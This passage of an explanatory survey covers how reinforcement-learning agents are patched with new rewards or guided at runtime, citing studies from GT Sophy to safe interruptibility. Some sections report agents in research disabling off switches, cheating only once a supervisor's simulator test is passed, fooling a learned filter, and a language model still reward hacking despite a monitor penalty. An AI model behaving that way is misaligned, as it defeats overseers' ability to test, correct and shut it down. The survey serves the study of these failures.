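In *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026) use a framework called REGUARD to look for rules of that kind. They apply it to three agents that other researchers built. Pensieve chooses the quality of streamed video, Sage decides how fast a computer should send data, and Park assigns incoming jobs to servers.

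A search program first looks for conditions in which the agent does much worse than it could. A low score isn't enough, since nobody can stream good video over a broken connection. For each sequence of conditions e, the program calculates the *regret*,

regret(e) = J(best alternative, e) − J(agent, e),

where J is the total reward. For Sage and Park, the alternatives are conventional methods that engineers wrote by hand. For Pensieve, a program tries every sequence of video qualities over a short stretch and takes the best. If the agent scores 20 and the best alternative 25, the conditions are hard for everyone. If the agent scores 20 and an alternative scores 90, the agent is making an avoidable mistake.

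In the worst conditions the search found, the three agents lost between 43 and 64 percent of the performance they could have had. In Park's case, a stream of small jobs arrived after a few bursts of large ones, and Park sent 97 percent of the smallest jobs to slow servers while fast servers stood idle. A simple method that sends each job wherever it will finish soonest put 81 percent of the same jobs on fast servers.

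REGUARD then compares the agent's choices with those of the better method, state by state, and learns rules with simple thresholds. One of Park's rules marks a state as risky if all of these hold:

- The new job is small.
- The servers' loads are uneven.
- Slow server 1 has more work than the least busy server.
- Fast server 9 would still have little to do after taking the job.

Other rules list the servers that are safe to use in a risky state. If Park's choice isn't among them, the guide uses the safe server that Park ranks highest. Sage sets a rate instead of picking from a list, so the guide raises or lowers that rate by a fixed step.

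The first set of rules removed between 79 and 85 percent of the performance gap in the worst conditions. Hè and colleagues then searched for failures of the guided agents, added them to the data and learned a new set of rules from all of it. After three such rounds, Sage's average gap in the worst conditions they could find had fallen from 64 to 4 percent. The rules also helped in difficult conditions that other search methods had found, removing over 90 percent of Sage's gap in two tests but only 22 percent of Pensieve's in another. Sage must make a decision every 10 milliseconds, and the rules raised the share of that time it uses from 41 to about 50 percent.

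These results also support the argument that rules don't disrupt good behaviour. All three guided agents did slightly better on normal traffic than before. Hè and colleagues compared this with several kinds of retraining, which made the agents worse on normal traffic. In the worst case, Sage's gap on normal traffic grew about fifteenfold from less than 2 percent.

But that comparison isn't evidence against changing the reward, because the retrained agents kept their old rewards and were only trained further in harder conditions. Those conditions came from the searches for failures and from random generation, and didn't include normal traffic. Training only on difficult cases can easily make an agent worse at easy ones, and mixing in some normal traffic would have been an obvious precaution.

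### Which reward the gains were measured on

In REGUARD's worst cases, the better behaviour earned more reward than the agent's own. Those are learning or shift faults by the score test. Most of the other gains also came from correcting such faults. Duttagupta and colleagues selected their corrections by the reward the agent had trained on, as did Tappler and colleagues. Fiandrino and colleagues measured bit rates and queues, but both are terms in their agents' reward.

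These studies give good evidence that a guide can improve an agent whose reward is right. They give very little evidence about agents whose reward is wrong, and the same methods could make such an agent worse. A program that selects rules by reward would keep any rule that helped the racing agent circle faster. A guide that copies the parcel robot's past choices would have no delivery to copy, because the robot has never made one.

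A guide can use a standard other than the agent's training reward. A shield enforces a written requirement, and a supervisor can enforce norms that the reward leaves out. Many robots have no training reward at all because they learn by imitating recorded demonstrations. In *Steering Your Generalists*, Nakamoto, Mees and colleagues (2024) keep such a robot's policy frozen and sample several possible actions from it at each step. A separate value function, trained on recorded robot data, scores the candidates, and the robot executes one with a high score.

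Guiding the agent with a value function at runtime requires no access to the policy's weights, so the researchers could use the same value function with five different policies, and it improved all of them. However, the value function can only choose among actions that the policy proposes. If every action a robot's policy proposes reaches for the wrong cup, the value function cannot make the robot reach for the right one.

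## When a changed reward causes new failures

A reward patch can fail even when engineers identify the fault correctly, because they must also predict how the retrained policy will behave. The agent may find another way to the same unwanted result, or become so cautious that it stops doing its job. A patch tuned in one training set-up may not work in another, and retraining can damage unrelated skills. Most of the documented cases come from games and simulations, where researchers can safely let an agent fail.

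### Penalising what the engineers can see

To penalise a behaviour, engineers need a way to recognise it. Those who penalised the parcel robot for putting parcels down could count each instance exactly, but to penalise false statements or dishonest code they would need a detector, and detectors make mistakes. Penalising what a detector flags can teach an agent to avoid detection while continuing the behaviour.

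In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested such penalties on Qwen3-4B, a small language model. They trained it to write code, answer patients' medical questions and write short biographies, with a loophole in each task's reward. In the biography task, for instance, the model earned reward for including more facts as well as for getting them right, so it could increase its reward by making facts up. They ran each version with ten different random seeds.

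In the coding task, most runs still ended in reward hacking despite a reward penalty for each answer that a monitor flagged as cheating. Depending on the type of monitor, the trained model solved slightly more or slightly fewer problems than before training. Either way, it did worse than a model trained on the same task with the loophole closed. A monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well the penalty would work.

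Better-designed monitors reduced hacking in the medical and biography tasks, in some cases to its rate before training. In the coding task, mixing in easier problems also helped, perhaps because the model could then earn more reward without hacking. Such penalties can therefore work, but if engineers know where the loophole is, closing it is safer because the reward then doesn't depend on a monitor.

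### Too timid, too aggressive, or too busy

A penalty that applies every time it should can still be too large or too small. In *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) trained an agent called GT Sophy to race against people in a realistic driving game. Its reward was a weighted sum of terms for progress along the track, overtaking, leaving the course, hitting walls, slipping tyres and several kinds of collision.

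Some of these terms corrected problems left by others. With the progress reward alone, the agent could learn to follow a fast opponent, which earned plenty of reward without risking a crash. A bonus for gaining ground on other cars corrected this, but the agent could have collected it repeatedly by dropping back and overtaking again. The researchers therefore made the agent lose a matching amount whenever an opponent gained ground on it. They also switched the bonus off in the two hardest chicanes at the Sarthe circuit, to discourage the agent from cutting corners to earn it.

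Collisions were harder to penalise correctly. Racing rules tolerate some contact, and human stewards decide who deserves a penalty, but the agent received only a signal that two cars had touched. Wurman and colleagues tried to penalise collisions according to blame. As they tried to model blame more accurately, the agents became more aggressive, until stewards and test drivers judged them much too aggressive. The paper doesn't explain why, but an agent penalised only for collisions it causes has no reason to avoid those blamed on another driver.

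They then chose to penalise the agent for every collision, whoever caused it. At Sarthe, where cars can exceed 300 km/h, this was not enough to prevent collisions, and raising the penalty made the agent "very timid". The surest way to avoid hitting another car is to stay away from it, which makes overtaking difficult. The researchers kept the general penalty moderate and added a second one for unsporting collisions. It applied when the agent hit another car from behind or from the side on a straight, or collided in a bend without having been hit from behind.

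To check that these penalties were necessary, they trained versions of the agent without some of them. Each version ran ten seven-lap races at Sarthe, with four copies of it racing against four copies of the final agent. The versions with fewer penalties drove notably more aggressively, and the stewards and test drivers found them much too unsportsmanlike.

The final reward was still a compromise. In October 2021, four copies of the agent beat four of the world's best players by 104 points to 52. In the race at Sarthe, however, the agents received two penalties for excessive contact, while the human team received one penalty and two warnings. The crowded start of that race was so difficult that the researchers used a separate policy for the first 2,100 metres and a slightly more competitive one after that.

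A bonus can also upset the balance between rewards. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, asked a language model to write extra rewards for agents in small grid-world puzzles. In one puzzle, DoorKey-8×8, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One generated reward gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward, so fifty steps earned a full point, as fifty messages did in the Diplomacy game. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal in about 5 percent of episodes. Wang and colleagues call this *reward flooding*, where small rewards at every step outweigh the reward for finishing the task.

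In the second common failure in their taxonomy, the language model misunderstands the environment. For example, it might use the wrong number for an action, so the reward applies to something the designer never intended. They also saw a few bonuses that were too small to make a difference, though these are hard to distinguish from ordinary training failures.

The table gives the share of episodes in which agents succeeded, averaged over ten training runs. For the third column, a language model wrote the extra reward in one attempt. For the fourth, it could revise the reward up to three times after seeing how an agent performed in short trial runs.

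| Puzzle | No extra reward | One attempt | With revisions | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Extra rewards helped a lot in the first two puzzles, where agents rarely reached the goal without them. In LavaGap and FourRooms, every extra reward lowered the average success rate. The drops after one attempt are hard to attribute to chance, but the runs varied enough that the drops after revision could be chance.

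The revisions relied on a simple alarm that went off when an agent's average reward exceeded 0.5 but it succeeded in fewer than 20 percent of episodes. That pattern can mean reward flooding, but an agent that has learned to fetch the key but not yet to open the door may also produce it. When Wang and colleagues removed the alarm, success in KeyCorridor rose from 71 to 100 percent. They suspect that false alarms had led the language model to rewrite rewards that were working. The evidence is thin because each figure comes from only three runs. Removing another alarm, which could not have gone off in such short trials, cut success from 71 to 18 percent, so chance can produce differences that large.

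It's also unclear how much the revisions themselves helped. The language model had received a list of common mistakes for the revisions but not for the single attempt, which gave the agents with revised rewards an advantage. When it had the same advice in both cases, revising showed no statistically significant benefit in any of six comparisons across three language models and two puzzles. Warning a designer about common mistakes beforehand may therefore provide much of the benefit of repairing them later.

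### Patches that suit one training set-up

Engineers usually find a reward by training an agent, watching it, adjusting the numbers and training again. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports that 92 percent of the 24 experts surveyed had designed their latest reward by trial and error. A reward patch is another round of the same process. Each round tests the reward with a particular algorithm and settings, so engineers can end up choosing a reward that suits those better than it suits the task. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that memorises its training data.

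The test used a grid world called Hungry Thirsty, which has food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without being hungry. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, it can't eat while thirsty, and on each step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty. A reward function here is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The true measure counts only the steps without hunger, but also rewarding the agent for quenching its thirst can help it learn faster.

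Booth and colleagues compared 5,196 such rewards under different discount factors, learning rates and training algorithms, usually with ten agents for each combination. Some rewards led to high scores in one set-up and low scores in another, and rankings of the rewards by the agents' true scores were largely uncorrelated across set-ups. A team that changes its discount factor or algorithm may therefore have to redo its reward design, even if the task is the same.

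This result may overstate the problem for teams that can train their agents for a long time. The researchers added up each agent's true score throughout training, so a reward that slowly led to excellent behaviour could rank below one that quickly led to mediocre behaviour. But the discount factor can also change which behaviour is best, as it does for the parcel robot, and extra training doesn't correct that.

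In a second study, 30 experts each chose an algorithm, its settings and a reward to train the best agent they could in the same world. Sixty-eight percent overfitted their reward to the algorithm and settings they had chosen. Fifty-three percent wrote a reward whose best policy differed substantially from what they wanted, even though the world had only two things to find. The experts tended to rate how good each situation was by itself, whereas an agent adds up the rewards over time.

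An agent's training set-up also includes the other agents in its environment. Wurman and colleagues kept GT Sophy's reward the same and changed only its training opponents. An agent that raced only against the game's slower built-in drivers became too aggressive, and one that faced aggressive opponents became less competitive. The same collision penalty could therefore seem too small or too large depending on the opponents. They eventually trained against a mixture of the game's drivers and agents from earlier experiments.

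### Skills lost in retraining

Retraining can change behaviour unrelated to the patch. A racing driver can gain speed and overtake by using another car's slipstream, the pocket of thinner air behind it. The chance may come only a few times in a race, or never, so Wurman and colleagues set up special practice situations for it when training the racing agent GT Sophy. The agent learned from random samples of its recorded driving, and when a run of samples contained too few examples of a skill, it often lost that skill between one stage of training and the next.

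The researchers reduced this by fixing how much of every sample came from each practice situation. But policies saved at different times still differed after overall performance stopped improving. A later policy might be slightly better at overtaking in a slipstream and slightly worse in a chicane. The reward was the same throughout, so even a perfect patch to the reward would not have prevented these changes.

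This also makes patches hard to evaluate. If an agent retrained on a patched reward becomes worse at chicanes, either the patch or the extra training could be the cause. Engineers can find out by retraining several times with the old reward and several times with the new one. If performance on chicanes drops equally in both groups, the patch isn't responsible. But this multiplies the training each patch requires, and GT Sophy took between 7 and 12 days to train for racing in traffic.

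### What a new reward can guarantee

Engineers would like to know before retraining that a better score on the patched reward can't mean worse behaviour by the intended objective. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when that is possible. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of a policy π under two reward functions. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

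J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Moving from π to π′ then raises the first return and lowers the second. If the available policies include no such pair, the rewards are unhackable, meaning that raising one return may leave the other unchanged but can never lower it.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. Suppose the written reward gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen. If the robot either cleans a room or leaves it, the two rewards are unhackable, because cleaning more of the rewarded rooms gains the owner at least 1 and neglecting the kitchen loses at most 1. If the written reward counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because the robot scores more for cleaning just the attic than for cleaning just the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

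Even the safer of those two rewards fails once the robot can act at random. A policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time earns an average of 0.5 under the written reward and 1.5 by the owner's values. A policy that cleans only the attic earns 1 under both. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the written reward but leaves the house dirtier on average.

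Skalse and colleagues studied environments with finitely many states and actions, where policies can choose actions with any probabilities. They call two rewards unhackable if no change of policy raises one while lowering the other. They proved that two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically, or if one of them gives every policy the same value. A reward that gives every policy the same value is useless for training because the agent has nothing to improve.

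The proof uses the fact that a policy's expected return is a weighted sum of rewards. The reward for each action in each state is weighted by how often the policy takes that action there, with later visits counting less. Each reward therefore has a direction in which changing these frequencies raises the return fastest. If the directions for two rewards differ, some small change in the policy raises one return and lowers the other. This holds even among policies that score close to the best, or that choose actions almost without randomness, because those policies can still change slightly in every direction.

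If the policies come from a fixed, finite list, however, and at least two of them differ in how often they visit states and take actions, every reward forms an unhackable pair with some other reward that is neither useless nor equivalent to it. The robot that either cleans a room or leaves it is one example. But someone still has to find that other reward, and training a neural network produces policies that no engineer has listed.

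The theorem also applies to the old and the patched reward. If both are useful and the patch changes the ranking of policies, it must reverse the order of at least two policies, not just break ties. The theorem doesn't limit these reversals to the behaviour that prompted the patch. Unless the patched reward ranks every policy exactly as the intended objective does, some policy change that raises the agent's score will make it worse at the intended objective. Potential-based shaping avoids these reversals because it preserves the ranking of policies, so it can't correct a wrong reward either.

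Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition may be too strict, because it counts tiny differences and behaviour that an agent would never discover. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change by accident, so it hardly matters that its reward doesn't include that outcome. A hackable reward also doesn't always lead to reward hacking.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less strict definition of reward hacking that starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving. The proxy reward must correlate with the true reward under the base policy, and reward hacking occurs when training on the proxy produces a policy that earns less true reward than the base policy. For a patch, the natural base policy is the one already in service. The patch has failed if the new policy does worse than the old one on the intended objective, which engineers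 can at least try to measure.

How often a hackable reward leads to actual hacking depends partly on the agent. By Skalse and colleagues' count, hacking occurred in five of the nine settings in the experiments that Pan and colleagues published in 2022. Those experiments varied network size, training time, how finely agents could control their actions, and how noisy their observations were. Improving any of these can help an agent do its job, but may also let it exploit a flaw that it previously couldn't. Pan and colleagues also found sudden drops in true reward, which are a particular problem for patches because a patched agent could pass every test and then fail after a modest upgrade. Their agents are old now, but the theorem gives no reason to think that more capable ones are safer.

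### Narrow corrections and old tests

Since no useful patch comes with a general guarantee, engineers have to limit what it changes and test the result. They can correct the reward only for transitions where the old one was wrong, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues try to do. Even a small correction can also change rewards that were already right, as happened with the parcel robot's penalty for putting down a parcel.

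Before retraining the agent, engineers can test a patched reward with the eight sanity checks that Knox and colleagues developed for finding flaws in reward functions. They can also take pairs of recorded runs that the old reward ranked correctly and see whether the new one still ranks them correctly. If it now scores a crash above a late arrival, they can fix the reward before training on it.

After retraining, developers should test the new policy in the situations that the old one handled well. Software engineers call this regression testing, and Wurman and colleagues used a version of it to choose which of GT Sophy's many saved policies should race against people. Each policy first raced against other agents, and the researchers discarded those with poor results on measures such as lap times and collisions. The remaining policies went through a fixed set of test situations, including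 starts and slipstream passes. A committee examined the scores, plots and videos and picked a few policies, which then raced each other in pairs. Finally, human test drivers raced against the best policies and described what they were like as opponents.

An agent's score on a patched reward can't show that the patch is wrong. Lap times, collision counts and drivers' opinions are useful checks because they don't come straight from the training reward. Racing against people also exposed a problem that tests against copies of GT Sophy alone would have missed. Eight copies could get through the first chicane at Sarthe fairly smoothly, but starts against people were chaotic, with a fair amount of bumping.

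Regression tests cover only the situations somebody included. The patched parcel robot would pass every test run in an empty aisle. Testing also can't remove a difficulty the engineers already know about. The GT Sophy car in pole position had a special policy for the start, but it still collided with a human driver in that first chicane and fell to last place before recovering to win.

### Comparing the old and new policies

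People who review a retrained agent may also expect it to be better, especially if they suggested the change. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) studied this with 280 people recruited online. Each person watched an agent collect coloured balls on a grid with lava tiles. The agent gained 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 points for a red ball, 3 for lava and 0.1 for each step.

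In each of five rounds, the participants pointed out actions they disagreed with and gave the actions they preferred. The system then selected the policy that agreed most often with the person's corrections, choosing from a small bank of policies trained beforehand on different rewards rather than retraining the agent. Three of the four groups then saw the old and new policies side by side and decided whether to accept the update. One group saw both policies on the board where they had given feedback, one on a random board, and one on a board chosen to maximize the difference in score. The fourth group saw no demonstration, and its updates took effect automatically.

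The researchers warned participants that an update could make the agent worse, but participants often still assumed that their feedback had helped. When an update was harmful, those who saw the original board correctly judged which policy was better overall only 42.0 percent of the time, worse than chance. Those who saw the board with the largest difference were right 72.7 percent of the time.

Optimism explains only part of the low figure. In the group without demonstrations, 74 percent of the updates improved the agent on the board where it had received feedback, but only 65 percent improved its average score over 18 boards. So at least 9 percent of the updates helped on the original board without helping overall, and they would have looked like successes if tested only on that board. An engineer who tests a patch only on the incident that prompted it runs the same risk.

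Replaying the original board was still the best way to judge whether the agent had improved on that board. People who saw the replay recognized a beneficial update 89.8 percent of the time, compared with 77.7 percent for those who saw the largest difference. The replay group also found it easier to see how their feedback had changed the agent. Overall satisfaction with the demonstrations was about the same in every group, so people's ratings would not have revealed which comparison led to better decisions.

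The final agents scored 9.77 on average when people saw the largest differences between the policies, 9.02 when they compared the policies on random boards, and 8.11 when updates took effect automatically. Part of the gain over automatic updates came from being able to reject an update. But both groups that compared policies had this option, so the choice of board also mattered.

The statistical tests treated the judgements as independent, although each participant made several, so the results are probably less certain than the reported significance levels suggest. The participants also weren't experts, and the grid was much simpler than a road or a hospital.

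The larger obstacle for engineers is that the system picked the most revealing board by comparing the two policies' scores under the same points that defined good performance in the study. Engineers with a faulty reward don't have such a measure, and if they pick boards by the patched reward, they may never see the harm that reward leaves out. They could instead look for situations where the two policies choose different actions, as Amitai and Amir did in an earlier method for comparing agents. This requires no reward, but a person still has to decide which action is better.

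## When runtime guidance stops working

A runtime guide does not directly change the agent's weights, but it may put a frozen policy in situations that were rare in training. If the agent is still learning, the guide's overrides become part of its training data, and it may learn to avoid them or never learn the skills that the guide supplies.

### When the policy is frozen

Suppose a rule keeps the robot vacuum cleaner out of the kitchen while someone is cooking. The rule works as intended, but the cleaner now spends half an hour in the hall with a full bin, whereas in training it drove straight through. Its neural network still returns an action, but few training examples shaped its output for this situation, so the action may be little better than a guess.

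Robots that imitate demonstrations have a similar problem. A small mistake takes the robot somewhere the demonstrations don't cover, where it makes a bigger one. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), a paper on learning from human corrections, cites earlier theory in which such errors can grow with the square of the task's length, but only in proportion to its length if people correct the robot in the states it actually reaches. An override can take a policy off its usual path in a single step. Hè and colleagues could catch such failures because they searched again after each new set of rules.

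A guide that relies on the agent's Q-values can also go wrong in familiar states, because those values assume that the agent's own policy stays in control. This is why the parcel robot stalled under the ban on putting parcels down. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) proves that the correct values for a fixed policy come from an equation that uses the actions the system actually executes.

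Engineers can estimate those values from runs of the guided agent without changing its policy, as long as the runs include some of the alternatives. For the stalled robot, waiting would then be worth 0 and moving 4.05, so a guide that used the new values would get the robot moving. But the engineers would have to repeat the estimate whenever they changed a rule.

Rules can also interfere with each other. Ten rules form 45 pairs and thirty form 435, so a team that adds a rule after every incident soon can't check all the combinations by hand. Suppose one rule forbids the cleaner to stand still in a doorway and another forbids it to move while a child is near. Either rule alone leaves the cleaner something to do, but if it is in a doorway with a child nearby, the two together forbid every action. Tappler and colleagues' program would then choose at random. Their guides each used only a few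 families of rules, so we can't infer much from their results about a list of fifty.

Engineers can avoid such dead ends by designing the limits together. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) describes safety filters that, like shields, keep a system in states where at least one action still satisfies all the limits.

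The old fault returns whenever the guide fails, so operators need to know how much the agent relies on the guide. The agent's score can hide this. In one test in *Learning When to Act* (2026), a safety filter overrode a learned pendulum controller on 80.6 percent of steps. Operators can detect such reliance by logging how often the guide acts.

### When the agent is still learning

Some operators let an agent keep learning after deployment, or train it again with the guide switched on. Langlois and Everitt model this with a *modified-action Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process assumes that the system executes whatever action the policy selects. The modified version adds a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that the system executes action a in state s when the agent's policy is π. Without a guide, this probability is π(a | s). Under a ban, it is zero for forbidden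 actions, and the probabilities of the allowed actions are scaled up proportionally so that they sum to 1.

P_A can depend on the whole policy, so the model also covers a supervisor who tests the agent in a simulator before letting it act. *Discovering Agents* (2022) redraws the model to show that the agent sees the state when it chooses, but not the result of the modification.

A small example shows why learning algorithms react differently to overrides. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse or fetch them from outside. When it rains, its operator has to shut it down and carry it in. In this simplified version with invented numbers, sorting earns 0.6 and ends the episode. Going outside earns nothing at first, but once outside, the robot can carry in a box for +1 or come back empty-handed for 0. Either action ends the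 episode. It rains on half of the trips, and when it does, the operator replaces "carry" with "come back". The discount factor is 0.9.

The training program records the action the robot executed. The robot learns from dry trips that carrying is worth 1, and from wet trips that coming back is worth 0. Each trip then gives a new estimate of the value of going outside, equal to 0.9 times the value of the next action. The learned value is the average of these estimates, but the algorithms differ in which next action they use. The table shows the result once the robot has learned the values of the actions outside and has almost stopped exploring.

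| Algorithm | Next action it uses | Dry trip | Wet trip | Average | Choice indoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The one with the highest value | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Go outside |
| Virtual Sarsa | One drawn from the robot's own policy | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Go outside |
| Empirical Sarsa | The one that the robot executed | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | Sort boxes |

Q-learning uses the value of carrying even on a wet trip, when the robot didn't carry anything. Virtual Sarsa does the same, because the robot would have carried the box under its own policy. Both therefore ignore the operator. Empirical Sarsa uses what the robot actually did, so the rain lowers the value of going outside below that of sorting. An evolution strategy, which tries whole policies and keeps those with the highest return, would also choose sorting, because its return is 0.6, compared with 0.45 for going outside.

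The result also depends on which action the training program records, which can be decided by a single line of code. If the program records "carry" even when the operator replaced that action, carrying seems to earn 1 on dry trips and 0 on wet ones, so its value is 0.5. Q-learning then values going outside at 0.45, and the robot stays indoors. Langlois and Everitt explain that recording the proposed action makes the override part of the environment, which Q-learning does take into account, so the agent can adapt to its guide.

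Ignoring overrides isn't always desirable. Langlois and Everitt trained four algorithms in two small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent from moving unless it has first disabled its off switch. In the other, a bottle of whisky gives a small reward but makes many of the agent's later actions random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa didn't disable the off switch, but they drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and an evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. An algorithm that ignores its supervisor because it doesn't account for changes to its actions will also ignore changes caused by damage to itself, unless its designers record the two kinds of change differently.

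A third experiment gave the agents a reward they could exploit. An agent could work in a simulator, where completing the task earned 0 and cheating earned 1, or in reality, where completing the task earned 2 and cheating earned 3. Before the agent acted in reality, a supervisor tested its policy in the simulator. If the agent cheated there, the supervisor aborted the real run, with a penalty of 3.

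Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose reality, tried to cheat, and lost 3 points of reward when the supervisor stopped them. Empirical Sarsa chose the simulator and cheated there for a reward of 1. The evolution strategy completed the task without cheating in the simulator, then cheated in reality for a reward of 3. Each algorithm learned the same behaviour in all 100 of its training runs. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low scores, because their failed attempts reveal the reward fault to the supervisor, whereas the evolution strategy hides it.

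Langlois and Everitt's proofs cover agents that store every value in a table, and their experiments were tiny. Even in these experiments, individual Virtual Sarsa runs fluctuated between disabling the switch and leaving it alone, probably because the learning rate was fixed. Agents that don't use tables can also adapt to a guide. Langlois and Everitt cite work by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to fool a filter that had learned which actions to block.

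### What safe interruption requires

Orseau and Armstrong call a learner *safely interruptible* if, despite interruptions during training, it still learns to act as if it would never be interrupted again. In their model, the agent follows a separate interruption policy, such as standing still, with probability θ × I(s), and otherwise follows its own policy. I(s) is the chance that state s calls for an interruption, and θ limits how reliably the agent obeys.

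They prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that ordinary Sarsa, which learns from executed actions, is not. Sarsa becomes so if each update draws the next action from the agent's own policy, as in the table's second row. The proof for Q-learning needs these conditions:

- The environment has finitely many states and actions, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- Rewards stay within fixed limits.
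- Learning rates shrink, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite while the sum of their squares is finite.
- The agent explores less and less, yet still tries every action in every state infinitely often, despite the interruptions.
- θ rises towards 1.

The requirement for endless exploration is difficult to meet because a box robot that the operator stopped at the door every time would never learn the value of carrying boxes. The proof therefore allows some interruptions to fail. One schedule that works sets θ, the probability that an interruption takes effect, to 1 − c/ln t at step t, with c no greater than 1. With c = 1, this probability is about 0.86 at step 1,000 and 0.93 at step one million.

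The program draws again at every step, so a missed interruption usually starts soon afterwards, but a robot at the top of the stairs may fall before the next draw. A smaller c makes the button more reliable, but the agent then explores less in the states where people interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether θ could rise faster.

Methods for safe interruptibility also assume that the reward is correct. If it isn't, a safely interruptible agent will keep trying to exploit the faulty reward whenever nobody stops it. Ignoring interruptions is also unhelpful when they are scheduled. A robot that someone switches off at two every morning should finish its job or put down its load beforehand. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that this may need a completely different solution.

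None of this affects agents with frozen policies, which can't learn to resist. Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether agents that learn by searching directly for a good policy could easily be made safe. Langlois and Everitt trained such an agent with an evolution strategy, and it learned to disable its off switch.

### Removing a safety filter after training

An agent that adapts to its guide may also come to depend on it. Hamilton and colleagues tested this with 880 agents on three simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, docking a spacecraft in two dimensions, and docking one in three dimensions. They trained some agents with a safety filter and others without one, using ten random seeds for each set-up. They then tested each final policy over 100 episodes, with the filter on and with it off.

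The table gives success rates for agents trained with PPO and one kind of filter. The filter simulates the consequences of the agent's action and switches to a backup controller if the action would leave no safe way out.

| Task | Penalty when the filter stepped in during training | Tested with the filter | Tested without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
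| Docking, two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking, two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking, three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking, three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

In two-dimensional docking, success fell by 58 percentage points without the filter. The penalty more than halved that drop but was also associated with a lower success rate when the filter was on. In three dimensions, agents trained with the penalty did well with or without the filter. Agents trained without a filter, but with a penalty for breaking a safety limit, also succeeded in both conditions and were consistently among the best in the study. This is a good reason to leave the filter out of training when nobody can get hurt, as in a simulator.

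The dependence may arise partly because, in the set-ups in the table, the program recorded the action the agent proposed with the result of the action the filter executed. By Langlois and Everitt's reasoning, this made the filter part of the environment. Without a penalty, an agent that approached too fast had no reason to slow down, because the filter always braked for it.

Recording the corrected action instead didn't stop the agents from depending on the filter either. The filter never let a dangerous action through, so the agents couldn't learn what such an action leads to. Orseau and Armstrong's method requires that agents can learn this, so it lets some interruptions fail.

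Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents "sometimes" become dependent and that the random seed decides which ones do. They cite the large spread of the results, but the spread in success rates can't show this. Any yes-or-no outcome with an average of 0.34 has a standard deviation of 0.47, which is the figure they report. It would be the same whether every agent docked in a third of its episodes or a third of the agents always docked and the rest never did. Success rates for each seed would distinguish these cases.

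Dependence on the filter was also more common with PPO than with SAC, an algorithm that reuses older experience. However, the researchers used rewards chosen with PPO in mind, and SAC struggled to learn docking at all, so removing the filter could not lower its success rate much.

A filter can still be useful in training. In *Learning When to Act*, switching off a filter and its penalty reduced the average time controllers could leave between updates in all three tasks, in one from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds. Because both were switched off together, we can't tell from this comparison which one had helped.

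### When takeovers become penalties

A human takeover shows that something went wrong, so an obvious way to learn from it is to subtract reward. *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) did this for simulated cars that had to turn left across traffic or keep their place in a traffic jam. It subtracted 10 at the first step of each takeover, the same as for a collision, and subtracted nothing for the later steps because the human was then driving.

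Wu and colleagues claim that this penalty leaves the best policy unchanged if the human's judgement is constant. Their proof treats the penalty as potential-based shaping, with a potential of −10/γ in states that the human finds unacceptable and 0 everywhere else. Entering an unacceptable state then adds the penalty, γ × (−10/γ) − 0 = −10. But returning to an acceptable state should add 0 − (−10/γ) = 10/γ, which is 10.53 with their discount factor of 0.95. If the agent returns one step after the penalty, discounting makes this reward worth exactly 10, which would cancel the penalty. The program never adds this reward, so the penalty can change which policy is best.

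That could help repair a reward fault, but it also makes the takeover penalty a reward modification, which carries the usual risk of setting the penalty too high.

The program also stores the penalty with the human's first action, because that was the action the car executed. This makes the state just before the takeover look worse, as intended, but it also makes the human's correction look worse. A separate part of the training makes the policy imitate the human, which may compensate.

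Wu and colleagues admit that people struggle to keep their judgement consistent, since it varies from person to person and with a person's mental and physical state. Their training runs didn't test this variation. They used a program that imitated a human driver and took over under fixed conditions. Even when they tested poor guidance, they made a third of the program's actions random but didn't change when it took over.

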